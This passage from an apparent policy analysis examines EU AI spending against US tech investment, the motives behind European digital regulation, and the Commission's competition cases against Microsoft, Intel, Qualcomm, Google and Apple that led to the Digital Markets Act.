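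A small budget explains well why the Commission preferred rules to subsidies, but it does not explain why Germany did too. The German federal government spends more than twice as much each year as the EU, so it could afford subsidies that the Commission could not. In its AI strategy it set aside €3 billion for 2019 to 2025 and added €2 billion in 2020, which comes to about €0.7 billion a year. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and the same again for 2022 to 2025. Germany also wrote its own laws for online platforms before the EU had acted, including one on illegal content in 2017.

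The pandemic recovery fund is also hard to reconcile with the view that the EU regulated mainly because it could not spend. In July 2020 national leaders agreed to let the Commission borrow up to about €800 billion, and governments had to devote at least a fifth of their recovery plans to digital projects. If a lack of money were the main reason for regulating, this should have reduced the EU's interest in rules, but within nine months of the agreement the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

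Majone's defenders reasonably reply that the borrowing was temporary and that national governments chose most of the projects, so the Commission's own spending power hardly grew. Even so, the theory is better at explaining which tools suited the Commission than why European politicians wanted to control technology companies.

### AI spending from 2018 to 2024

The Commission's Coordinated Plan of December 2018 aimed to make Europe the leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI. The EU budget would provide €1.5 billion for research and innovation in 2018 to 2020 and at least €1 billion a year from 2021. The target, including spending by national governments and private companies, was €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020 and then €20 billion a year over the following decade.

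The Court of Auditors found that the EU spent €1.4 billion from 2018 to 2020, close to its target. In 2021 and 2022 it spent another €1.4 billion, €0.6 billion short of its target, largely because lawmakers did not adopt the new research programme until April 2021. Investment from all sources exceeded the target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap between EU and American AI investment more than doubled over those years. The Commission left its targets unchanged.

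The auditors also found that the Commission had no documented analysis behind the €20 billion target, had not specified how to measure progress towards it, and did not know how much each country would contribute. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public AI spending. By mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had no national AI strategy. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) cites an OECD estimate of about €257 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2023, most of it spent on putting AI to use rather than on research. By that count, investment was more than twelve times the target, but Europe remained far behind in making models.

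Much of the EU's own money went to projects with few commercial results:

- A pilot fund for AI and blockchain companies had paid out about €394 million by the end of 2022, including private co-investment. The auditors sampled 20 recipients and found that 60 percent had not demonstrated a breakthrough in AI, while about half were based outside the EU. The fund excluded companies that needed more than €100 million.
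- The European Innovation Council's fund, which invests directly in young technology companies, had put only €43.8 million into AI by the same date.
- The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion for facilities where companies could test AI in realistic conditions. The Commission had committed €110.8 million.

Research grants had similar problems. AI projects produced fewer patent applications per euro than the wider research programme. In one project on cybersecurity for autonomous cars, the plan for using the results grew from about eight pages to 117, but no commercial product followed. A German company that had received EU money to improve software for AI hardware sold itself to an American firm in 2021 and transferred its intellectual property to it. The responsible EU agency did not object.

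The auditors called for larger and better-focused investment, with clear targets and someone in charge of coordinating it, though their findings would also support a sceptic who thinks the EU spends badly. Several of the failures came from delay and from spreading money thinly, and both are more likely when a small budget is divided among many countries and programmes.

In April 2026 the Commission marked the first anniversary of its new AI plan by highlighting €1 billion in funding calls, mostly from existing programmes. Open Future pointed out that this matched the yearly amount promised in 2018. The Commission cannot create new money in the middle of a budget period, so it tends to relabel money it already has.

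American technology companies moved in the opposite direction. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent about $65 billion on buildings and equipment in 2018. Their forecasts to investors in February 2026 came to roughly $650 billion for the year, close to three times the entire EU budget. At an exchange rate of $1.18 to the euro, the EU's goals compare with that spending as follows:

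| Yearly goal set in 2018 | As a share of the four companies' capital spending in 2018 | As a share of their planned spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion from all European sources | 36% | 3.6% |
| €1 billion from the EU budget | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The comparison is rough, because the companies' totals include warehouses and offices and the European goals include research and adoption. It still shows how quickly a goal that looked serious in 2018 became small. The United States outspent Europe mainly through private investment. The Court of Auditors put American government spending on AI at $3.3 billion in 2022. *Winning the Race for AI Without Picking the Winners* (Foss, Hedling and colleagues, 2024) reported private AI investment of $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.2 billion in the EU in 2023. European governments would have had to replace the missing private capital as well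 as match American public money.

### Whether Europe could afford to catch up

Martens argued in October 2024 that the EU had already lost any chance of matching the leading computing centres with public money. In January that year the Commission had proposed opening its network of nine scientific supercomputers to AI start-ups, under the name "AI factories". The network had a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its machines contained at most a few thousand of the Nvidia processors that developers use to train large models. Martens compared this with Meta's 600,000 chips, which at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion.

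He then assumed that each generation of chips loses its value within a year. Bringing all nine European sites up to Meta's level would therefore cost $162 billion a year, which he called "simply beyond the financial resources of the EU". This figure is too high. The 600,000 chips represented the computing power of all of Meta, not one centre, so Europe would not need nine times as many to match it. Companies also keep using older chips for years after better ones arrive. But even a single purchase of $18 billion would take almost a tenth of the EU's yearly budget, and Meta's spending has grown several times over since then.

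Martens's more important argument was about revenue. Microsoft can put a new model into its office software, and Google can put one into search and advertising, so each can spread the training cost over a huge number of customers. A European start-up with free computing time would still need that many customers. Without them, it would probably turn to an American company for distribution, and European taxpayers would have helped to train a model for an American platform. Chauty made a similar complaint about CII, which had engineers and subsidies but too few ways to sell.

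He therefore advised Europe to "prosper below the frontier". He argued that most of the economic gain from AI would come from hospitals, factories and offices using it, often through smaller models adapted to one task. Companies can build these from existing models at a fraction of the cost. He said the EU should reduce regulatory uncertainty, deepen its venture capital markets and allow most partnerships between start-ups and large technology companies. Bologa similarly argued for raising demand, noting that 13 percent of European companies called AI core to their business, against 49 percent in the United States.

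Companies were already moving that way. Kaltheuner and colleagues found that young European AI firms tended to build applications on other companies' models and cloud services. Aleph Alpha, a German company that politicians had presented as a national hope, had recently turned from training its own large models to helping customers use AI.

The objection is that a country can use a technology widely and still depend on its suppliers. Foss and colleagues warned that without strong companies of its own in the AI supply chain, Europe would lose leverage as international relations became more transactional. They accepted that the EU could not match American or Chinese subsidies and doubted that officials could predict which companies would succeed. They wanted public money to lower barriers for many start-ups by providing computing power, data, training and finance. Their network of think tanks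 received funding from Google, which sells cloud services to start-ups and has an interest in how Europe spends such money.

Francesca Bria, an innovation economist writing in the AI Now collection, went further, warning that Europe could remain a "passive consumer" exposed to other countries' strategic interests. She proposed a publicly supported "EuroStack" of European digital infrastructure, which would begin with digital identity, payments and data systems and favour open AI models that do not tie users to an American cloud. This would reduce Europe's dependence in some areas without paying for the largest models, but it would still need far more money than the EU had been spending.

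Martens accepted that his strategy would leave Europe partly dependent on American models. He thought openly available models would limit the risk, and that both sides would lose if the market split. He estimated that investing €1 trillion a year in leading models would pay for itself only across the combined economies of the EU, the United States and the other advanced countries. If political relations broke down, Europe would have to subsidise its own computing centres with little hope of a normal return, a subsidy he called "the price for geopolitical independence". Europe would still be partly dependent, since, as Bologa pointed out, the centres would run on chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

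## Why European governments chose to regulate

The Commission's small budget made rules a convenient tool, but European politicians, judges and officials had other reasons for wanting to control technology companies. Some of these are older than the companies, and they do not all lead to the same policy. A belief in privacy leads to limits on what companies may do with data, while fear of dependence on foreign suppliers can lead as easily to subsidies as to rules.

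### Privacy as a fundamental right

EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, separate from the older right to a private life. Both are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Parliament and the Council to make rules on data protection. The GDPR is based on that article, so lawmakers were carrying out a treaty duty when they passed it.

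Supporters of these laws usually trace them to twentieth-century dictatorships. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion, which helped the German occupiers find Jews during the Second World War. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. In France, the newspaper Le Monde revealed in 1974 that the government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number, and the outcry led to a privacy law and a national data protection authority in 1978. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court blocked parts of a national census and held that people have a right to decide how others use their personal data.

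These disputes were mostly about government computers, and Hesse's law covered only public bodies. In 2004 James Whitman, a legal historian at Yale, offered an explanation that fits the regulation of companies better. He argued that nineteenth-century French and German courts protected people's image and reputation because they were extending to everyone a respect for personal honour once reserved for aristocrats. On his account, Europeans fear that others, including newspapers and companies, will damage their public dignity, while Americans mainly fear the state entering their homes.

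Judges, data protection authorities and the European Parliament have held to this belief most consistently. In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Parliament backed its version of the GDPR by 621 votes to 10. The revelations strengthened support for the law, which the Commission had already proposed in January 2012. Interior ministers were less consistent. In 2006 the EU required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years so that the police could use them. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that law in 2014.

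### Keeping private power dispersed

A second motive comes from ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought that the economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm developed at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. German courts had enforced cartel agreements since the 1890s, and by the 1920s cartels controlled prices and output in much of German industry. Eucken and Böhm concluded that private economic power could threaten freedom as much as state power, because powerful firms would capture a weak government. They wanted the state to write and enforce strong rules that kept markets open, and otherwise to stay out of business decisions.

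Of the four motives, only ordoliberalism explains both European doubts about subsidies and European enthusiasm for rules. Ordoliberals distrust both monopolies and governments that choose which firms to favor, because both replace competition with private or political influence. West Germany adopted its competition law in 1957, the year of the Treaty of Rome, which banned dominant firms from abusing their position.

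American antitrust law started from a similar worry about concentrated power, but courts changed course in the late 1970s under the influence of economists at the University of Chicago and the lawyer Robert Bork. Courts have since mainly asked whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. The US Supreme Court said in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is lawful in itself and helps attract investment. The EU treaty, by contrast, lists unfair prices among its examples of abuse.

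Suppose a free search engine with 90 percent of the market starts to show its own hotel-booking service above rival booking sites. Under the American test, a court would want evidence that travellers paid more or got worse results. An ordoliberal regulator would care more that the rival sites had lost a fair chance to reach customers, because without them the market might never produce something better. The ordoliberal approach protects against harm that is slow to appear, but critics say it can also protect inefficient rivals and leave consumers worse off.

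Scholars disagree about how much ordoliberalism shaped EU law. David Gerber, an American legal scholar, credited German thinkers with a large role. Pinar Akman, a competition lawyer in Britain, studied the negotiating documents for the Treaty of Rome and concluded in 2009 that the drafters had cared mostly about efficiency. The Commission moved closer to the American approach in the 2000s by putting more weight on economic effects. The United States has also moved closer to the European approach, and in 2024 a US judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

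The influence is easier to see in recent platform law. In January 2021 Germany gave its competition authority the power to restrict companies of "paramount significance" across several markets without first proving abuse. The Digital Markets Act took the same approach a year later, and a German Christian Democrat, Andreas Schwab, was the European Parliament's lead negotiator on it. Experts on AI policy share the concern about concentration. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of a panel of European policymakers, academics and campaigners. Of the 22 people who answered the first round, about 55 percent were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democracy, compared with 46 percent for disinformation and 41 percent for discrimination by algorithms. The panel was small and included only two people from industry.

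### Fear of dependence

The Commission's worries about its cloud providers, foreign access to data and interrupted service, both rest on specific American measures.

The worry about data centres focuses on the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. Under the text published by govinfo, the American government's legal publishing service, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether it keeps the data inside or outside the United States. If an American judge approves a warrant for emails in a Dublin data centre, investigators can serve it on the provider's American headquarters without asking an Irish court. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities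 without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* defends the Act as a clarification of existing law. It says that countries have long been able to demand data from any company within their jurisdiction, wherever the company stores it, and that investigators must still meet the usual American standards of evidence. The EU has weakened its own objection on this point with a 2023 regulation that lets a prosecutor or judge in one EU country order a provider serving European customers to produce data regardless of its location.

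The threat of interrupted service became real at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court, in The Hague, is independent of the EU, although all EU countries supported its creation. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Any person or company that gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. Court staff quoted by the Associated Press said that Microsoft had cancelled his email address, and Khan moved to a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

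Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial does not settle who disconnected the account of Khan, the court's prosecutor, since Microsoft could have cut off Khan while still serving the court. Many European politicians nevertheless took the episode as proof that Washington could cut off a European institution's technology services.

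The effects on individual judges are better documented. The French judge Nicolas Guillou and his Canadian colleague Kimberly Prost lost access overnight to companies such as Amazon, PayPal and Visa, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025). Some European banks also close the accounts of people under sanctions because they fear for their business in the United States, although American law does not directly require it. Lawyers call this overcompliance. In February 2026 Guillou told journalists in Brussels that the same could happen to members of the EU's own institutions (Agence Europe, *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns*).

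On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reported that American companies had six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us". The US Treasury issued temporary exemptions the same day, including one for some telecoms and business software, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), thought the exemptions offered little reassurance because Washington can withdraw them at any time and nervous companies will leave anyway. He cited a court official's estimate that over 90 percent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies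 at the start of 2025.

The International Criminal Court had begun to prepare for more US sanctions. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company that the German government owns. By September 2026 it no longer used Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch news agency report based on the Financial Times. It had also paid staff months in advance in case its payroll failed. Other ties to American companies were harder to cut. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes an evidence-management programme that the EU helped to fund. The programme's main software came from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and Microsoft helped to build the system.

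The EU has a law meant for such cases, a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from obeying listed foreign sanctions. JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions* reported that in 2025 Slovenia asked Brussels to use it after the United States sanctioned a Slovenian judge. Sexton doubts that it would work, because a bank forced to choose between a European fine and losing access to the American financial system would pay the fine.

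Regulation is therefore a weak answer to this fear. The EU can make Microsoft treat its customers fairly, but it cannot release Microsoft from American law. The fear has had more effect on what governments buy. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collects 22 cases in which European public bodies decided to move away from the dominant software. In the 15 cases from 2005 to 2018, most bodies cited cost or the difficulty of leaving a supplier, and only one cited digital sovereignty. In six of the seven cases since 2020, they cited sovereignty, sometimes alongside cost. Sarkar chose prominent cases instead of a random sample, so the numbers are better evidence that governments' stated reasons for switching have changed than that governments switch more often.

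### Influence abroad

EU rules often change how companies behave in countries that never adopted them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU was then the only jurisdiction that could have this influence alone across many fields, from privacy to chemicals, and she set out five conditions for the effect.

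Suppose a company runs a messaging app worldwide and earns €300 million a year from it in the EU. A new EU privacy rule would cost the company €40 million a year there.

1. The market is large enough that the company would rather comply than leave.
2. The EU has officials and courts able to enforce the rule.
3. The EU wants a stricter rule than other countries have. Otherwise the company would design its app for the stricter country.
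4. The rule follows the users. The company could move its headquarters to Singapore, but its European customers would stay in Europe and the rule would still apply. Rules on bank deposits or investment funds have less reach, because capital can move.
5. The company finds it cheaper to run one version of the app than two. If a separate version for the rest of the world costs €30 million a year and earns only €20 million more, the company will apply the European rule everywhere.

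The company might then ask its home government to adopt the EU rule so that domestic rivals face the same costs, which can lead to similar laws outside the EU.

The fifth step fails if looser rules are profitable enough. In the example, a company that could earn an extra €200 million outside Europe would run two versions. Apple gave iPhones the EU's standard charging port worldwide in 2023, because making two kinds of phone is expensive. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers everywhere in 2018. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones shortly before the GDPR applied.

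It is less clear how far the prospect of influence abroad led Europeans to regulate. Bradford saw that influence largely as a by-product of rules written for the EU's own market. *Brussels Effect*, a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that awareness of this influence encouraged the EU's "regulatory zeal". Cato's argument fits the later laws better. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". But the main privacy and competition laws had other origins, and politicians would probably have wanted them even if no other country had followed.

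### Publishers, telecoms operators and rivals

Companies that stood to gain from regulation also pressed for it. Newspaper publishers had lost advertising to Google and Facebook, and they wanted payment when search engines showed extracts from their articles. Germany gave them that right in 2013. The publisher Axel Springer then stopped Google from showing extracts, but its traffic from Google's search results fell by 40 percent, and it gave Google a free licence in 2014. Publishers concluded that a national law was too weak, and they won an EU-wide right in the 2019 copyright directive. Publishers' groups have also filed competition complaints about Google's advertising business.

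Telecoms operators, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica, had less success. They argued that a few American companies generated most of the traffic on their networks and should help pay for them. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner and a former head of France Télécom, was sympathetic, and the Commission consulted on the idea in 2023. The EU's telecoms regulators had found no evidence that the platforms were free-riding, since internet users already pay for their connections. Most governments were sceptical too. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States not to introduce such a fee.

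Rival technology companies mainly use the competition rules. Anyone with a legitimate interest can file a formal complaint, and the Commission must give reasons if it rejects one. Complainants may also comment on the Commission's charges. A small firm can therefore obtain an investigation that it could not afford to run itself. Complainants have included Spotify of Sweden, the French cloud company OVHcloud, and American companies such as Yelp, Epic Games and Slack. Microsoft and Google have also complained about each other, Microsoft in 2011 and Google in 2024.

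These interests influenced the Commission's choice of targets, but they cannot explain why the laws passed. The companies that opposed the laws had more money, yet the Parliament approved the Digital Markets Act in July 2022 by 588 votes to 11. The digital industry spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of lobbying. The largest spenders were American.

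### Public opinion

European voters favour control of AI in general terms. In spring 2024 a Eurobarometer survey, which the Commission pays for, asked about 26,000 people across the EU whether robots and artificial intelligence "require careful management". Some 84 percent agreed, down from 88 percent in 2017. The wording invites agreement, because few people would oppose careful management. The same survey found that 62 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively, so support for rules does not imply hostility to the technology.

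In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries, most of them outside the EU, how much they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

Neither survey included a question on whether people would accept later access to products or higher prices in return for stricter rules. Sarkar also analysed more than 700 comments about European software on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, and found people willing to put up with missing features to avoid American products. These commenters had chosen to join a discussion of the subject, so their views are weak evidence of what the average voter thinks.

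### How governments divide

France has wanted both strict rules and public support for European suppliers. It introduced a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue in 2019, after Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland had blocked an EU version. It also asks cloud companies that handle sensitive government data to be protected from foreign laws. France tried to put a similar condition into an EU security certificate for cloud services, but the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the opponents, and the Commission dropped it from the draft in 2024.

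French governments have not always followed their own advice. The state chose Microsoft for its national health data platform in 2019. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that a National Assembly inquiry later called the arrangement a failure in every respect and estimated that public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers. According to a National Assembly hearing, the platform chose Scaleway, a French cloud company, in 2026. The inquiry praised the gendarmerie, a national police force, which began to adopt free software in the 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on less than 2 percent of its computers.

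Germany had strict privacy and competition laws but was cautious about anything that might provoke American tariffs on its cars. In 2021 the Netherlands joined France and Germany in asking for a stronger Digital Markets Act, but it opposed rules that would exclude American cloud providers. The Nordic countries generally favoured open markets and worried that EU rules would burden small firms. Sweden and Denmark had successful technology companies and close ties to the United States.

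Ireland had the clearest financial interest in light regulation. Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft run their European businesses from there, and the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimates that three foreign companies pay roughly two-fifths of the country's corporation tax. Ireland's data protection authority is also the lead privacy regulator for most of the large platforms. Yet Ireland accepted the main digital laws. It could not have blocked them alone, and they spared the companies based there from having to follow different rules in each country.

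By 2026 Germany and the Netherlands had moved closer to France's view that Europe should depend less on American technology. Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor in May 2025, had said on election night that Europe must gradually become independent of the United States. His coalition planned a common set of digital tools for public administration, built on European technology, and in November 2025 he and President Emmanuel Macron held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The northern state of Schleswig-Holstein was already replacing Microsoft software in its administration. But Germany also joined France in asking for a delay to parts of the AI Act.

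The Netherlands changed more sharply because it hosts the International Criminal Court. In 2025 the Dutch parliament passed eight motions in favour of moving government away from American technology, including through state-owned alternatives. The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reported in November that ministers had only weeks to find a way to maintain the court's international payments, a task the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called "challenging".

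Denmark's digital ministry and its two largest cities announced in 2025 that they would phase out Microsoft products. The cities cited uncertainty about the American government, which was then demanding control of Greenland. Finnish researchers interviewed in Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) thought the sanctions on the court could be the turning point that makes Europe seriously reduce its dependence.

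## Competition cases and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission's oldest power over large technology companies comes from Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission has used it against Microsoft, Intel, Google and Apple, among others. Several of these cases took more than a decade and changed little in the market, which led the Commission to propose the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

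### How an abuse case works

An investigation often starts with a complaint from a competitor. Officials collect documents and data, and if they think the company has broken the law, they send it a formal list of charges called a statement of objections. The company can read the file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission then drops the case, accepts binding promises from the company or adopts a decision finding an abuse. The company can challenge that decision at the General Court and then, on points of law only, at the Court of Justice.

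Officials begin by defining the market, which can decide the case. They ask which products customers would switch to if the company raised its price by 5 or 10 percent, or made a free product slightly worse. In the Android case, Google argued that its phone software competed with Apple's. The Commission replied that Apple does not license its software to other phone makers, so a company like Samsung could not switch to it. The Commission therefore counted only operating systems that a phone maker could license, and Google had more than 95 percent of that market outside China.

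A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. The courts presume dominance when a company's market share is above 50 percent, and the Commission also considers how hard it would be for a newcomer to enter the market. Dominance itself is legal, but a dominant company may not do some things that a smaller rival can, such as paying customers to buy only from it.

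The hardest step is to show that the conduct was an abuse rather than ordinary competition. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors, and its customers insist on Intel for 80 of them, so a rival such as AMD can compete only for the other 20. Intel charges €100 per processor but takes 10 percent off all of them if the computer maker buys all 100 from Intel, for a total of €9,000. If the computer maker buys only 80 from Intel, it loses the discount and pays €8,000, which leaves €1,000 for the other 20. A rival would therefore have to charge €50 or less per processor to match Intel's offer. If a processor costs Intel €60 to make, a rival with the same costs would lose at least €10 on every sale. If Intel's cost is €40, the rival could match the offer and still make a profit, and the discount would just be a good price. Lawyers call this the as-efficient-competitor test. Companies like it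 because it protects aggressive pricing, while critics point out that a new rival in a digital market is rarely as efficient as the leader until it has won some customers.

If the Commission finds an abuse, it orders the company to stop and usually lets the company choose how. The Commission can also order the company to sell part of its business, but only if no lighter remedy would work as well.

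The Commission calculates fines under guidelines from 2006. It multiplies the company's yearly European sales of the products concerned by up to 30 percent, depending on how serious the abuse was, and then by the number of years the abuse lasted. It can raise the fine for repeat offenders or for very large companies on which it would otherwise have little effect. The total may not exceed 10 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

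The Commission followed these steps closely when it fined Intel in 2009. Intel's yearly sales of the relevant processors in Europe were about €3.85 billion. The Commission chose 5 percent, near the bottom of the scale, which gave about €193 million. The abuse had lasted five years and three months, and the guidelines count a period of less than six months as half a year. The Commission therefore multiplied by 5.5 and reached €1.06 billion. Intel's worldwide turnover in 2008 was about €25.6 billion, so the cap was about €2.56 billion and did not affect the fine.

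### Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm

The American computer company Sun Microsystems complained in 1998 that Microsoft was withholding technical information that Sun's server software needed to work properly with Windows. In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by withholding this information and by building its media player into Windows, which put rival players at a disadvantage. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to share the information and sell a version of Windows without the player. The General Court upheld almost all of the decision in 2007.

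The remedies worked badly. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions of Windows, so hardly anyone wanted the one with fewer features. It was slow to supply usable technical information and then charged too much for it. The Commission imposed further penalties of €281 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008, and the General Court cut the second to €860 million. Microsoft settled another case in 2009 by promising to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. A 2011 update left the choice screen off about 15 million computers for 14 months, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise.

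Intel's case shows how hard it can be to defend an economic argument in court. The Commission found that Intel had given discounts to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or nearly all their main processors from it. It also found that Intel had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or cancel particular computers with AMD processors. The General Court upheld the decision in 2014 without examining Intel's criticisms of the Commission's as-efficient-competitor calculations, so the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the General Court found errors in those calculations and annulled the findings on discounts. It cancelled the whole fine because it could not tell how much of it was for the other payments. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

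The findings on Intel's payments to delay AMD computers still stood. The Commission fined the company €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court cut the fine to €237 million in December 2025, more than 16 years after the original decision.

In 2018 the Commission fined Qualcomm, an American maker of phone chips, €997 million for paying Apple to use only Qualcomm's 4G chips. The General Court annulled the entire decision in 2022 because officials had not kept proper records of some meetings with other companies. The court also found that they had given too little weight to evidence that Apple had no suitable alternative to Qualcomm's chips for most of its phones, in which case the payments could not have shut out a rival.

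### Google and Apple

Google's first case concerned its price-comparison service. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010, according to the website Tech Policy Press. It found that Google placed its own service at the top of search results and demoted competing services, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services equally. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

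Google complied by letting rival comparison sites bid for places in the shopping box. Many of these sites complained that they now had to pay for visibility they had once earned through ordinary search rankings, and that the box still helped Google.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes the three kinds of contract that the 2018 Android decision covered. Phone makers had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser to get a licence for Google's app store. They had to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and mobile networks that installed no rival search service on an agreed range of phones. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, its largest competition fine.

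Google won a small part of its appeal. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the General Court found in 2022 that the Commission had misapplied the as-efficient-competitor test to the revenue-sharing contracts and overstated how much of the market they covered. The court annulled that part of the decision and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld the rest of the decision. It held that the Commission does not have to show in every case that an equally efficient competitor would lose business, and that the judges could take into account users' tendency to keep the apps that come with a phone. This should make later cases easier for the Commission to win than its case against Intel.

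Google began showing new Android users in Europe a choice of search engines. At first it made rivals bid for places on the screen, and it made them free only in 2021. Google still handles about nine in ten searches in Europe. Its supporters see this as proof that people prefer it, while its critics say the remedy arrived years after users had formed the habit of using Google.

In 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over AdSense, which places search advertisements on other companies' websites. Google's contracts had banned rival advertisements or reserved the best positions for its own. Google removed these clauses in 2016. The General Court annulled the decision in September 2024 because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long the clauses applied.

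The advertising technology case concerned automated auctions for advertising space on websites and apps. Google owns tools for the advertisers who buy space, a tool for the publishers who sell it and the leading exchange between them. The Commission found that Google favoured its own exchange, for example by giving it the value of the best rival bid in advance. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion and said that only selling part of the business seemed likely to end the conflict of interest. Google proposed changes that November but did not offer to sell anything.

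Apple's case began with a complaint from the music service Spotify in 2019. Apple charged a commission of up to 30 percent on subscriptions bought inside iPhone apps and barred music services from telling users in the app about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In March 2024 the Commission banned this restriction and fined Apple more than €1.8 billion. The usual calculation gave only about €40 million, because Apple's commission income from the services concerned was small. Vestager compared that sum to a parking fine, and the Commission added a lump sum of €1.8 billion as a deterrent. Apple appealed.

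| Case | Commission's decision | Original fine | Fine after court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (server information and media player) | 2004 | €497 million | €497 million (2007) |
| Intel | 2009 | €1.06 billion | €237 million (2025) |
| Google Shopping | 2017 | €2.42 billion | €2.42 billion (2024) |
| Qualcomm (payments to Apple) | 2018 | €997 million | none (2022) |
| Google Android | 2018 | €4.34 billion | €4.125 billion (2026) |
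| Google AdSense | 2019 | €1.49 billion | none (2024) |

The courts left in place about two-thirds of the €10.8 billion in these fines. The Commission won most clearly when it relied on how a company had affected its rivals' access or visibility, and it did worst when its case depended on detailed calculations or on the share of a market that certain contracts covered.

### Why the Commission wanted rules in advance

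The Shopping case took almost 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment. The Android inquiry began in April 2015, according to PPC Land, and ended 11 years later. Companies can change their conduct before the final judgment, but a small rival may already have closed by the time the Commission issues its decision.

Each decision also covered only the conduct that officials had investigated. The Shopping decision barred Google from favouring its own price-comparison service, but travel sites with the same complaint about hotels or flights would have needed a new investigation, with its own market definition and evidence of harm. Because the Commission usually let companies design their own remedies, they could comply in ways that barely helped their rivals.

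Under the DMA, the Commission no longer has to define a market or prove harm in each case. The drafters took many of the duties directly from earlier cases. The ban on self-preferencing came from Google Shopping, and the right to advertise cheaper offers outside an app store came from Spotify's complaint. Ordoliberal distrust of private power also influenced the drafters.

Under Article 102, a company can argue that its conduct benefits customers, and a court can decide that the Commission misjudged the effects, but the DMA has no general defence of this kind. Some of its duties will therefore forbid harmless arrangements, such as a convenient link between two of a company's services. The Act's supporters accept that risk in exchange for speed because they think the delay in the old cases did more damage.

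### How the DMA works

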